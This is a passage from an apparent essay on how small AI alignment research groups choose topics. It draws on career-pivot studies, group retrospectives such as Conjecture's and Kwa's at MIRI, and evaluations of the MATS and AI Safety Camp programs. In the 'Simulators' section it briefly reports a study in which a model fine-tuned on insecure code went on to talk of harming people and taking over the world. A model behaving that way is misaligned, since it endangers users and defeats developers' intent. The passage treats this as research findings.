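If scientists stopped at the first success, though, they should usually pursue the latest topic they had tried. Liu and colleagues excluded the roughly one fifth of scientists who focused on a topic they hadn't worked on before, and found that the rest chose their latest topic in 32.7% of cases, slightly less than the 33.6% that chance predicts. The difference is too small to count against recent topics, but it does show that scientists didn't favor them. Nor did scientists favor the topic that had brought them the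 most citations or the one on which they had published most. Many apparently went back to something they had set aside, which is a good reason for a group to keep usable notes on directions it has dropped.

The study includes only scientists with at least 15 papers and careers of at least 20 years. It leaves out anyone who explored for five years, found nothing and left science, so exploration probably looks safer in these records than it was.

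### Why both findings can be true

Hill and colleagues compare single papers, while Liu and colleagues compare the order of phases in a career. The size of a pivot depends on what the author has done before, so once she has published on a new topic, her next paper on it is a smaller pivot.

If pivoting caused the whole gap between 7.4% and 2.2%, a researcher who wrote 13 papers close to her earlier work could expect 0.96 highly cited ones. If she spent the first three on unrelated topics and then stayed close to her previous work for the other ten, she could expect 0.81. If she moved to a distant topic for every paper, she could expect 0.29.

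The three exploratory papers therefore leave her with about 0.15 fewer highly cited papers. She makes up the loss if exploring leads her to a topic where 9% of her later papers are highly cited instead of 7.4%. Churn is so harmful because the researcher who keeps moving incurs the penalty 13 times and never gets this benefit.

The two studies also define a change of topic differently. Fenn's topics before his streak included dimers (pairs of joined molecules) and the behavior of molecules at hot surfaces. A chemist could work on both while citing much the same journals, so Liu and colleagues would count the change as exploration, while Hill and colleagues would count it as hardly any pivot. Much of the exploration before hot streaks may have been of this kind, which carries a smaller penalty.

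### Small teams and the argument over disruption

Scientists also tended to work in smaller teams before a hot streak and in larger ones during it. This fits an earlier argument by Wu, Wang and Evans that small teams open up new problems and large teams work out existing ones. They made it in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), which *Nature* published in revised form in 2019.

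Their evidence depends on a disruption index, which is calculated from how later papers cite a given paper. The index is (*F* − *B*) ÷ (*F* + *B* + *R*), where *F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite only its references. It approaches 1 if later papers cite the paper without its references, and −1 if they always cite them together.

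Across more than 50 million papers, patents and pieces of software, the disruption index fell as teams grew. Scientists working alone were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes and controlled for topic.

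Wu and colleagues also report two findings that are less encouraging for a small alignment group. The only consistent exceptions to the pattern of small teams producing more disruptive work were fields such as engineering and computing, where people publish mainly at conferences and the database covered only journals. Small teams with grants from major government agencies were also no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, or that a team may feel bound to the plan it was paid to carry out.

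Critics object that the index depends heavily on how many references a paper has. Suppose a paper has an *F* of 30, a *B* of 10 and an *R* of 60, which gives an index of 0.2. Its author then adds one popular reference. Fifteen of the 30 papers counted in *F* also cite that reference, so they move to *B*, and 900 papers that cite the reference but not her paper are added to *R*. The index drops to −0.01, although her idea hasn't changed.

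Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, report that the average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. After adjusting for this growth and other differences, they found that team size had a tiny effect on disruption, which turned positive at eight or more authors. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that five years of citations are too few, because small teams' papers take longer to catch on. With ten or more years of citations, they found that larger teams were again less disruptive.

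Huang and Xie revived the dispute in October 2026 with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as long as those of single-author papers. Larger teams then scored as more disruptive, whether Huang and Xie counted citations over two years or thirty. However, the deletions may themselves favor large teams, because the index then ignores some of the work those papers built on.

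Huang and Xie also proposed a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. The index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it is much better at distinguishing prize-winning papers from ordinary ones.

In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) tried the new index on a Nobel-winning paper that extended another team's months-old discovery of an exotic state of matter. The old index gave −0.55, as one would expect for an extension, but the new one gave +0.61. They show that a reference can produce a negative score only if it has more than half as many citations as the paper itself. A famous paper will therefore score well against most of its references, whether it developed or disrupted their ideas. That would help the new index pick out Nobel-winning papers even if it measured fame more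 than disruption.

Lin and colleagues also compared papers with the same number of references, which is a more direct test than deleting some of them. Teams were still more likely than single authors to write papers in the bottom 5% of the old index, those that most clearly extend earlier work. But this result covers only one end of the scale, so it doesn't show that small teams are more likely to overturn earlier work. An alignment group may have good reasons to stay small, but it shouldn't base that choice on the disruption index.

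### How much carries over to alignment

The pivot measure would work badly on alignment research, much of which appears at conferences, as preprints or in forum posts. Someone who moved from interpretability to AI control might cite the same machine learning conferences as before and seem not to have pivoted, while a move to decision theory would look like a very large pivot. Hill and colleagues also left out papers with fewer than five references, which would exclude many forum posts.

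The penalty may also be smaller in a new field. A scientist who pivots leaves some of her skills behind and has to compete with people who have spent years on her new topic. That competition is often less of a problem in alignment. There was no accepted definition of agency when Garrett and colleagues set out to find one, so they weren't far behind the experts.

The first problem remains, and the pandemic suggests that it matters. COVID-19 was new to everyone, yet researchers from distant fields still did worse than those from closer ones. A security engineer who takes up AI control probably has an advantage over a philosopher, even if neither has read a paper on it. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's interpretability teams kept most of their skills when they changed their goals, so the change probably set them back less than the announcements suggested.

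Citations are a poor measure of whether an alignment group achieves its goals, since people seldom cite a report that persuaded them to cancel an experiment. The findings on the pivot penalty and hot streaks both depend on citation counts, so neither study shows whether changing topics led to safer AI.

Nobody assigned these scientists to explore or focus, either. The records don't show how long a group should explore, but they give some reason to begin with topics close to what its members already know. When choosing a focus, the group should reconsider everything it has tried, including directions it dropped months ago. If it moves to a distant subject, it should expect the first paper to be weak and plan to stay long enough to write several more.

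## What happened to independent alignment groups

Career records show that a scientist changed topics, but seldom why, or what she learned from the topic she left. A group's own account can explain both, but few groups publish one, because people have little reason to write about a project that fizzled out, and good reason not to if they still need money. Those who do write often want something from their readers. Three of the organizations below advertised jobs in their accounts, and Thomas Kwa used his to look for collaborators. These cases can show how a practice worked or failed, but not how often small groups succeed.

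### A year at MIRI with an occasional mentor

Thomas Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett started a project at MIRI in September 2022 to characterize the "sharp left turn", an idea of MIRI's Nate Soares that an AI system's abilities may at some point carry over to new situations much better than its good behavior does. The members looked back on the year in an online dialogue, *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Barnett says they thought of eventually writing the equivalent of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the paper on mesa-optimizers. They later shifted to trying to understand how an idealized agent would reason about the consequences of its actions.

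Three more people joined during the year. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience. Soares mentored them one week in six, for about four hours a day. That gave them about 20 hours over five working days, more than weekly one-hour meetings would have. But if someone took a wrong turn the day after he left, he might not point it out for five weeks. Kwa would have preferred short weekly meetings, but Soares said he would find those more taxing.

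Soares was trying to teach Kwa's team deconfusion, which means turning a vague worry into a problem that someone can work on. You look for two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and one that it isn't, then study concrete cases and try to prove theorems until the conflict goes away. Kwa had heard that researchers at CHAI, an academic center for AI safety, once did something similar when they studied how to infer people's preferences from their behavior. There were proofs that this is impossible in general, yet people guess each other's preferences all the time. The CHAI researchers moved on to ordinary theory and experiments fairly quickly, but Kwa's team never reached that stage.

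Kwa found the first step mysterious. In one exercise, a driver passes a cliff without swerving. She feels that she could have swerved, but in a deterministic universe she couldn't have. Kwa thought this conflict was only a confusion about the word "could", and he never worked out how Soares found productive conflicts.

For most of the year, the team would look at a problem, decide it was intractable or not what they wanted, and drop it after a few days to a few months. Kwa feels they learned very little from these problems, which would make this a clear case of churn.

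Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, remembers it differently. In a typical project, he wanted a simple model of an agent that learns more about the world without changing what its goal means. He started with an agent that represents the world as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and the probabilities connecting them. This agent could replace one part of the diagram with a more detailed one and leave its goal mostly unchanged. Barnett noticed that the agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. To fix that, they had to let it predict its own future planning, which caused further problems. They patched a few of these and left the rest.

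This led them to questions other researchers had already studied, about how an agent can reason about its own later reasoning. Gillen says that none of his insights were new, but that he respected the earlier work much more after running into the reason for it himself. So a year that trained one member could be churn for another, and the team could find out only by asking.

Some of the lost time went to work that Soares didn't find promising. When Kwa asked for something concrete to do, he and Soares came up with two side projects, one on how neural networks imitate a style. Kwa worked on them on and off for a few months, went back for advice, and learned that Soares wasn't very excited about either. Barnett says the team often lost multiple months this way.

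Soares replied after the others had finished. He had only skimmed the dialogue, and he warned that he might misremember events from a year earlier. As he recalls it, he never offered to mentor anyone, but Hebbar asked him to. He was happy to provide money but reluctant to provide much of his attention, and they settled for a little of it, knowing this wasn't ideal. On the side projects, he remembers saying that he didn't see how they would help, but that Kwa should go ahead if he felt he could learn something. He was trying to show Kwa how to follow his own curiosity. He adds that he would have been running experiments on a small model himself if he had known how to solve alignment with them.

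Kwa thought this reply added important context, and it does. The team saw its mentor one week in six because that was the most he was willing to give, not because of bad planning. Kwa also says the team would definitely not have been a better bet without Soares, since the point of the project was to learn how he thinks. But the reply doesn't excuse the months of work on things Soares had no hopes for. Even a mentor who is rarely around can write one line about each project, saying what he expects from it and what would make him stop.

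The team also had few chances to hear from outsiders. Members needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the group, because he worried that the ideas would help AI companies build more capable systems. But the members were there to absorb his way of thinking, so they couldn't easily tell which of their later ideas were partly his. They had to have a long conversation before sharing anything, which Kwa says strongly discouraged them from sharing at all. When they finally talked to a researcher named Buck, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had known about them.

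Gillen thought the secrecy rules were basically reasonable. Kwa proposed a compromise: such a group would work in public until it started producing impressive results, and only then go private. That seems right for beginners, who are much more likely to be stuck than dangerous, provided they can recognize an impressive result before they post it.

By September 2023 the team had not produced a paper comparable to *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Kwa was disappointed with the output, and Gillen called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment, though he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life. Hebbar was still working on a direction he had started in June and credited Soares's mentorship for it. Barnett had become better at seeing how alignment proposals would fail. The members benefited, but newcomers elsewhere can't get the same benefits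 from reading a paper.

### Conjecture's first eight months

Conjecture, a company in London, was founded in March 2022 by three founders with five early employees. It aimed to solve alignment, together with others. Some of its staff studied the internal workings of neural networks, some looked for better ways to think about language models, and some worked on the philosophy of how to do alignment research. The company also ran Refine, built its own software for running large models, and looked for investors.

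Conjecture judged in *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Its interpretability team had spent months on a paper that proposed polytopes, flat-sided regions in the space of a network's activity, as a better basic unit than neurons, but Conjecture called the idea's practical use negligible. It also regretted spending months on one long post, "Simulators", instead of running short projects aimed at specific disagreements between researchers.

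Conjecture says it polished its research because it wanted to impress funders and because its staff were afraid of embarrassing themselves. The effort to impress funders took a few months and helped less than expected. The polish also doesn't seem to have made the work clear. Some outside researchers found many of the posts hard to understand and thought they offered too little evidence. An author can spend weeks improving a post's prose and diagrams without saying what would show it to be wrong.

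Conjecture decided to concentrate on fewer directions, work in much shorter cycles and publish sooner, including work that might look stupid. It also set a demanding test for interpretability: a breakthrough should let researchers do something concrete that they couldn't do before. This test is a good way to stop a team from mistaking effort for progress, but it is less fair to a new concept, because other people need time to find a use for it. "Simulators" came out in September 2022, and Conjecture gave its verdict on November 23, less than three months later.

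### The later life of "Simulators"

The post appeared under the pseudonym janus. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus’ Simulators* explains that earlier theorists had sorted future AI systems into types, such as an oracle that only answers questions, and argued over which would be safest. Janus argued that language models like GPT fit none of these types, and called the models simulators and the characters they produce simulacra. A model that has learned to continue any text can continue a physicist's lecture or a murderer's confession, and it would be a mistake to attribute either person's goals to the model.

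Conjecture thought that the post had probably sharpened newcomers' intuitions, but that experienced researchers, who already had their own, didn't find it helpful. That may have been true in 2022, but in February 2026 three very experienced researchers at Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah, built on the same idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a language model first learns to imitate a huge range of characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They don't claim the idea is original, and they list janus among six earlier sources.

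Marks and colleagues use the idea to explain some odd experimental results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, it also began to produce text about harming people and taking over the world. In their account, a malicious character might slip insecure code into someone's program, so training on such examples makes the Assistant more like a malicious character in general. If the requests openly ask for insecure code, a helpful character would write it too, and in that case the wider misbehavior didn't appear. Developers can therefore change the requests in the training data so that the unwanted behavior no longer suggests a bad character.

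In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. This makes sense if the model can learn about the character it plays the same way it learns about anyone else.

Other researchers also use the vocabulary. *Heads or Tails* (2025) tries to define exactly when one system simulates another. It separates simulators from simulacra, and its author first encountered the idea in janus's post. *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes the underlying model as a simulator and the persona as something that unfolds within it. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* credits janus with the original work, though its author doubts that the approach will make superintelligent systems safe.

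"Simulators" meets the definition of a durable result, and Conjecture gave up on it too early. It is harder to say how much would be different without it. Jacob Andreas, another of the six sources, also published in 2022, and people would probably have started talking about the characters in language models anyway once chatting with the models became common.

The idea also has limits that its popularity can hide. Suppose a web page gives the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the page from left to right has to factor the product. Predicting what people write can therefore require abilities they lack, and a reader who thinks of the model as an imitator of humans may wrongly expect its abilities to stop at human level. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model has goals of its own behind the Assistant, which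 is probably the most important question for safety.

### What became of the faster cycles

By November 2022, Conjecture's interpretability team felt they had learned more in two months of short cycles than in the previous six. One early product was Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, published the next month. The team described it as preliminary, incomplete and deliberately unpolished, and said they were sharing it early so that others could build on it.

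They wanted to undo superposition, but nobody can check the answer in a real network. So they made artificial data from known components, twice as many as the data had dimensions, and combined only a few in each example. Then they trained a sparse autoencoder to reproduce each example, with a penalty that kept most of its internal units switched off. To their slight surprise, the units came to match the original components.

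The method worked almost perfectly when the autoencoder had one to eight times as many units as there were ingredients and the penalty was neither too strong nor too weak. The results on a small language model looked so different that the researchers wanted to run more experiments before drawing conclusions, but they published what they had.

The team didn't stay together long enough to test the faster cycles properly. Conjecture moved to a new agenda called cognitive emulation, which aims for AI systems that reason in limited, humanlike ways, and many of the interpretability researchers left. *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* reports that the team has had little time for the project since. When outsiders repeated the experiments on artificial data, all three authors had left the company and the original code was proprietary. *[Replication] Conjecture’s Sparse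 Coding in Toy Models* describes how they wrote their own version and released it for anyone to extend.

Work on the idea continued after the team ended. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, including Lee Sharkey from the Conjecture team, applied it to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024). Anthropic's researchers had been working on the same approach independently, so the report probably sped up the research more than it changed the outcome. By January 2025, sparse autoencoders had become a popular tool.

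That same month, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) compared trained language models with models whose settings were random, and found that the usual measures of an autoencoder's quality were broadly similar for both. A random model hasn't learned anything, so a good score can't show that the autoencoder has found what a trained model learned. Together with Google DeepMind's negative results from the same year, this suggests that the report may have helped start an unusually well-documented line of research that turned out to be a dead end.

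This history doesn't settle how long a research cycle should be. A reader of Conjecture's retrospective objected that people who made real progress on alignment seem to have done it by thinking about the problem for a long time, and asked how the company chose what to do in a two-week sprint. "Simulators" took months and the autoencoder report was done quickly, yet people outside the company built on both. The polytopes paper also took months, and Conjecture itself couldn't say how to use it. Outsiders could use "Simulators" and the autoencoder report the same week. The first gave them words for something they had seen in their own conversations with models, and the second gave them a method simple enough to reproduce without the code.

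### From a mathematical theory to a large organization

*Risks from Learned Optimization* also spread by giving people terms they could use. The nonprofit Timaeus has instead focused on applying one branch of mathematics, singular learning theory, to alignment. The theory relates what a model learns to the geometry of its possible parameter values. Timaeus's head of research, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics for this work.

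In June 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) to found a new nonprofit. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the launch under the name Sequent. Two weeks later the founders renamed it Resolution after discovering that a friend's startup, launched about a month before theirs, was also called Sequent (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

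In its launch announcement, Resolution describes Timaeus's agenda as one of the few in alignment to connect pure theory with practical uses on models with billions of parameters. This is the founders' own opinion, in a post that also advertises jobs. The AISI team's decision to join is better evidence, because that team had run a £30 million funding program for alignment research and knew plenty of alternatives. But it had already worked with Timaeus, so it wasn't a neutral judge.

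The founders wanted a merger because the two sides' research was complementary. They think singular learning theory could reveal when during training a developer can best influence a model's behavior, but not what the behavior should be. Scalable oversight, the AISI team's specialty, is meant to supply the training signal, but this requires knowing which habits a model is likely to pick up. Two separate organizations that swap ideas every six months would take three years to have as many exchanges as people in one building can have in a week.

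Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It will let a handful of research directors choose what to work on and whom to hire, to keep what it thinks makes small teams work, such as focus, opinionated leaders and little time spent on coordination. It originally hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million, and *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports more than that from a single funder. A proposal from a group that a large funder favors can crowd out other projects, and the founders say they will argue for funding smaller groups too.

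Growth on this scale shows that Timaeus convinced people who control money and jobs, but not that its results have changed how anyone builds AI. Resolution says that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory, which included Timaeus, has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale.

### Two newer groups

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, grew out of a funding application to AISI. Arcadia was already running programs with AISI and wanted to hire researchers who would work with AISI's alignment team. It later applied to Coefficient Giving for computing costs. By June 2026 the team had eight members. According to *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (draganover and Robertson, 2026), the team is trying to write a document that describes everything a model does, based only on its behavior, to test debate between models as a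 way of supervising them, and to automate some alignment research.

*Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* describes how one team hired. The team paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours on a research proposal, and graded the proposals without knowing who wrote them. Applicants had to find a gap in current AI safety research, explain how they would approach it and say how they would get the results to people who could use them. The team reported that it would have judged research ability about as well from this test and references alone, and that the interviews mostly showed whether people would fit in.

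The test cost about $10,000, much less than a year's salary for the wrong person. It also comes close to testing the hardest part of exploratory research, choosing a question, but a four-hour proposal can't show whether its author would notice in month three that the question was a bad one. Nobody can check that yet, because the team was four months old when it wrote the post and had no finished results or abandoned directions to report.

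The project got useful criticism early. A reader asked how anyone would know which of two documents describes a model's real motives if both predict its behavior equally well. The answer in the comments was that a simpler or more natural description should count for more. That's a reasonable start, but it depends heavily on what "natural" means, and the team can now find out how much this matters before it has spent a year on the project.

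Coordinal Research had a harder time. Its founder wanted to build a platform where a safety researcher could type a request, such as repeating a published experiment with one change, and get back a report with a record of everything the AI agents had done. The founder started in late 2024, raised $125,000 from investors and parted with two cofounders. The plan changed several times. The organization switched between being a nonprofit and a company, and for a while the team tried to sell tools for overseeing AI agents before the founder returned to the original idea.

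In early 2026 the founder made a last attempt to improve the app and the system's score on RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks for AI agents. After a month of work and about $30,000 of computing, the average score had risen from 0.547 to 1.624. But a friend who tried the app in February couldn't figure out how to use it. The founder decided to stop unless someone would pay for the work, and in April a funder turned down a proposed $1 million budget, citing too little research experience.

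Very little of this is still in use. AI companies added many of the same features to their own coding agents, and newer models matched the benchmark results. The founder now thinks the benchmark runs should have come six to ten months earlier, because they gave quick feedback and outsiders could understand them. Instead, the platform kept growing because it never seemed ready to show. The founder also suspects that a small grant can do harm if it keeps a project going without paying for enough work to find out whether it succeeds. In the stopping model, such a grant pays for more months but leaves *q* too low for those months to be worth much.

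### Where the groups differed

| Group | Research experience | Feedback on the work | Criticism from outsiders | Left for others to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's team | A year and a half or less, apart from a physics degree | From the mentor, one week in six | Came late | A frank dialogue, but little research by September 2023 |
| Conjecture | Mostly early in their careers | After months, then in short cycles | Invited more after November 2022 | "Simulators", the autoencoder report, the retrospective |
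| Timaeus, now part of Resolution | Senior leaders | From theory and experiments together | From research partners | A research agenda on learning theory |
| Arcadia team | Chosen by work test and references | Close contact with AISI's team | Within four months | A guide to hiring and starting up |
| Coordinal | One founder doing three jobs | Benchmark runs only near the end | Came very late | A postmortem |

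This table is weak evidence of why groups failed, because people explain a failure by whatever they remember going wrong, and successful groups may have had the same faults. For example, Janus wrote "Simulators" without fast feedback, and it still did well.

The timing of criticism is the most useful difference because a group can change it very easily. Kwa's team was near the end of its project when it met the critic who would have changed Kwa's mind. Coordinal's founder spent more than a year building the app before watching someone struggle with it. Conjecture published no rough work in its first eight months because it was too worried about embarrassment. In the first two cases, one conversation would have been enough, and it could have happened in the first month. A group that can't share its ideas widely can still book a confidential meeting with one skeptical outsider before the work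 begins.

Experience is much harder to arrange. Kwa concluded that research experience matters more than he had thought, especially in an area where a problem must be both tractable and relevant and beginners keep choosing problems that are only one of the two. Gillen agreed that more experience would have helped, but pointed out that this is always true. Funders and employers seem to agree with Kwa. Coordinal lost its last chance at funding partly because it lacked experience, and Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. Resolution's founders admit that recruiting experienced researchers may leave fewer to start other groups or teach newcomers, even though they expect new ideas to become more valuable as AI takes over routine research.

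## Mentorship programs

Mentorship programs pair newcomers who lack research experience with experienced researchers. The mentor supplies a question, notices when a result looks wrong, and often writes a reference at the end. This gets newcomers started quickly, but those who spend three months on a mentor's question get little practice at finding their own questions.

### From application to extension

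MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, is the largest mentorship program in AI safety. In summer 2026 its fellows worked for 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or remotely. In its call for applications, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing, meals and travel.

MATS chooses its mentors first, then lets them pick their fellows, because it thinks mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. Most of the exploring therefore happens before fellows apply, when MATS decides which mentors to support. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview from January 2026, co-executive director Ryan Kidd compares MATS to an index fund. It spreads its support over many theories of how to make AI safe, including a few long shots, so the program can explore widely even if each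 fellow explores very little.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026), an analysis of five rounds of admissions, describes the selection stages. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short, then graded the rest against written rubrics. For experimental work, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical skills for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Roughly 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers.

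Applications are a poor guide to how well fellows do. In three earlier cohorts, applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. A commercial programming test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors rated them. The test may still have been a useful filter. In winter 2023–24, 40% of the people MATS admitted had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants, so the remaining differences in fellows' scores may have been too small to predict their ratings.

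Fellows work full-time on a project that fits the mentor's research and usually meet the mentor about once a week, but Kwa's team at MIRI saw its mentor one week in six. Filan reports in *MATS mentor selection* that the median fellow in one program shared a mentor with only one other person.

Each fellow also has a research manager, a staff member who helps with planning and with problems that come up between meetings. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow thought the manager had saved about ten productive hours over the program and valued the help at $1,000, while the median mentor valued it at $3,000. That cohort also had to write a research plan and give a presentation. One former fellow complained, fairly for such a short program, that such assignments took a lot of time away from research.

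About 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. In a retrospective on its spring 2024 extension, MATS reports that many participants were far from publishable results when the main program ended. One of them, Sara Price, called the extension the most valuable part of the program because it is less structured and leaves more time to explore independently. People who want to learn exploratory research may therefore get most of their practice after the first 12 weeks.

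MATS is still changing its format. It moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, shortened its first autumn program to 10 weeks (September 28 to December 4), and added a track for people who want to found organizations. The winter 2027 program goes back to 12 weeks and offers a stipend of $6,400 a month.

### Where alumni end up

By early 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows over four years. They had co-authored more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations. According to Kidd, about 80% of alumni who took part before 2025 worked in AI safety or security, and about 10% had co-founded organizations or teams. These percentages leave out the large recent cohorts.

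Figures on alumni careers depend heavily on who replies. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them, or 46%, answered. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research. The true share for all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if nobody who didn't answer was doing alignment research, to 90%, if all of them were. The 78% includes the 29% who were doing research independently, some of whom may have wanted a job and not found one. One respondent had been applying for positions in the field for years and found short-term grants too stressful.

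Many fellows were already moving into alignment research before they applied. At the start of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked its 63 fellows what they would probably be doing without it. The most common answer, at 24%, was independent alignment research without a mentor. Another 13% would have done it with a mentor, and 21% would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment. These answers are guesses, but they suggest that MATS often changes how quickly or how well people do alignment research, and less often whether they do it.

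The founders give the strongest evidence of a larger effect. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says the company almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. According to a more cautious response about Timaeus, something like the group's agenda would probably have existed anyway, but MATS probably brought it forward by more than a year. Founders have good reason to be generous about a program that helped them, but the Timaeus response sounds like an honest attempt to work out what would have happened without it.

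### What the 2025 survey can show

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni again and received 123 replies. *MATS fellow selection*, which names no author, includes an analysis of those replies. It uses MATS's applicant records and mentors' ratings and recommends changes to the next admissions round, so it is almost certainly an internal document. A remark that one data problem had been "Saved to project memory" suggests that an AI agent did some of the work. The text is also inconsistent with the numbers in places.

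One disagreement concerns what alumni gained. The analysis concludes that professional connections and a stronger résumé dominate and that alumni mention skills less often. These are the counts:

| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-on-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
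| Other | 6 |

Skills rank first by a small margin. The conclusion could still be right if you count the résumé, the connections and the reference together, which gives 75 mentions. But if respondents could choose several answers, those mentions could come from as few as 30 people. Skills were also ahead in the 2024 survey. When asked how MATS had helped them get through job applications, 49% of alumni mentioned better skills and 38% mentioned credentials that employers recognize.

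In the same survey, 82% of alumni called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. A small group without a senior researcher may therefore be able to reproduce some of what MATS offers. However, these peers had all been selected through a competitive application, which a small group can't easily reproduce.

The employer figures in the 2025 survey are hard to believe. They show 94% of respondents in the newest group working at an AI safety organization and 100% at a leading AI company. Some jobs might count as both, but hardly that many. The accompanying text also gives a different figure for safety organizations, a range of 50 to 80% or more. It is safest to ignore both columns.

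The publication figures are more plausible, but they need some interpretation. Here each cohort includes the people who stayed for its extension.

| Cohort | Respondents | Any publication since MATS | Paper at a top conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 10 | 100% | 70% |
| 6 | 23 | 74% | 43% |
| 7 | 30 | 73% | 30% |
| 8 | 33 | 36% | 18% |

Timing explains most of the eighth cohort's low figure. The cohort took place in summer 2025, and its members answered the survey during the program or just afterward, when many had only begun the extension in which they would finish a paper. The analysis also counted a blank answer as a no. Mentors' average ratings barely changed between the sixth and ninth cohorts, so the figure probably doesn't mean that MATS grew too fast and admitted weaker people.

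To compare cohorts properly, MATS would have to ask each one the same question the same length of time after the program, perhaps 18 months. In a discussion of the summer 2023 program, MATS staff thought it took 3 to 12 months before they could evaluate a fellow's research and career. That may be long enough to evaluate a career, but it takes years to recognize a durable research result.

### How many researchers a program adds

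AI Safety Camp is a shorter and cheaper program in which newcomers form project teams with a research mentor. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* tried to estimate how many alignment researchers the camp had added to the field. Arb discloses that the camp's organizers commissioned the assessment, that two of Arb's directors are alumni of the camp, and that the assessment presents one of them, Gavin Leech, as a typical researcher the camp produced.

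The assessment followed 101 people from three online camps. Of these, 21 had no publications on AI or AI safety beforehand and at least one afterward, not counting the camp project. Sam Holton, who carried out the assessment, then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

A survey gave a much lower minimum of 1.6%. Four of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, which is four out of 249 people if nobody who didn't reply would have said so. Holton settled on a range of 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence.

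A camp for 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000, depending on its format. Arb estimated a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, with extremes of $6,000 and $60,000. If 1.6% of participants became researchers, the cost per new researcher would be between $37,000 and $187,000. Uncertainty about how many researchers the camp produces affects the estimate about as much as uncertainty about its budget.

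Publications by former participants are weak evidence that the camp caused them, because people who sign up for an AI safety camp are more likely than most to publish on AI safety later, whether or not they attend. Comparing participants with rejected applicants would help, but a commenter recalled that the 2018 camp admitted about 80% of applicants, which leaves few people to compare.

MATS costs more per person. Kidd estimates that each additional fellow costs $40,800. MATS therefore spends about $82,000 for each researcher it adds to the field if half of those fellows would otherwise have stayed out, and $204,000 if only a fifth would have. Neither figure includes the mentors' time. In winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors said that taking another fellow would have slowed their own projects.

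AI Safety Camp and MATS are hard to compare on value for money because the camp usually reaches people earlier, and some of them go on to MATS. One commenter on the assessment left a job and spent four months on a camp project while taking an introductory course. They then attended MATS and its extension, and had been doing independent research for about a year. All three programs could count that person as a success. Apollo Research has founders from both MATS and AI Safety Camp, and both programs cite it when describing their results.

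In a hand-built dataset of 647 participants and alumni of nine AI safety and governance fellowships, 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand and 11.1% did another one afterward. At MATS, 15.1% had come from another fellowship and 6.9% went on to one, while at ERA, 9.5% had come from another and 20.2% went on to one. MATS therefore seems to come later in a typical career.

The person who compiled the data thought 11.1% was surprisingly high for programs meant to lead directly to a job. The true figure is probably higher, because the dataset includes current participants, who haven't had time to start another fellowship. But a second fellowship isn't necessarily a waste, since a recent graduate may need six months, while three may be enough for an engineer who needs a first project in the field. It would be more worrying if people moved between fellowships because each one gave them a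 new mentor's topic without teaching them to choose their own, but the dataset doesn't show why people took a second one.

The same person also estimated that about 4.5% of these fellows had joined leading AI companies in roles outside the safety teams. If a program helps people get those jobs, a funder worried about the pace of AI development might count that as a harm.

### Mentors and students in other sciences

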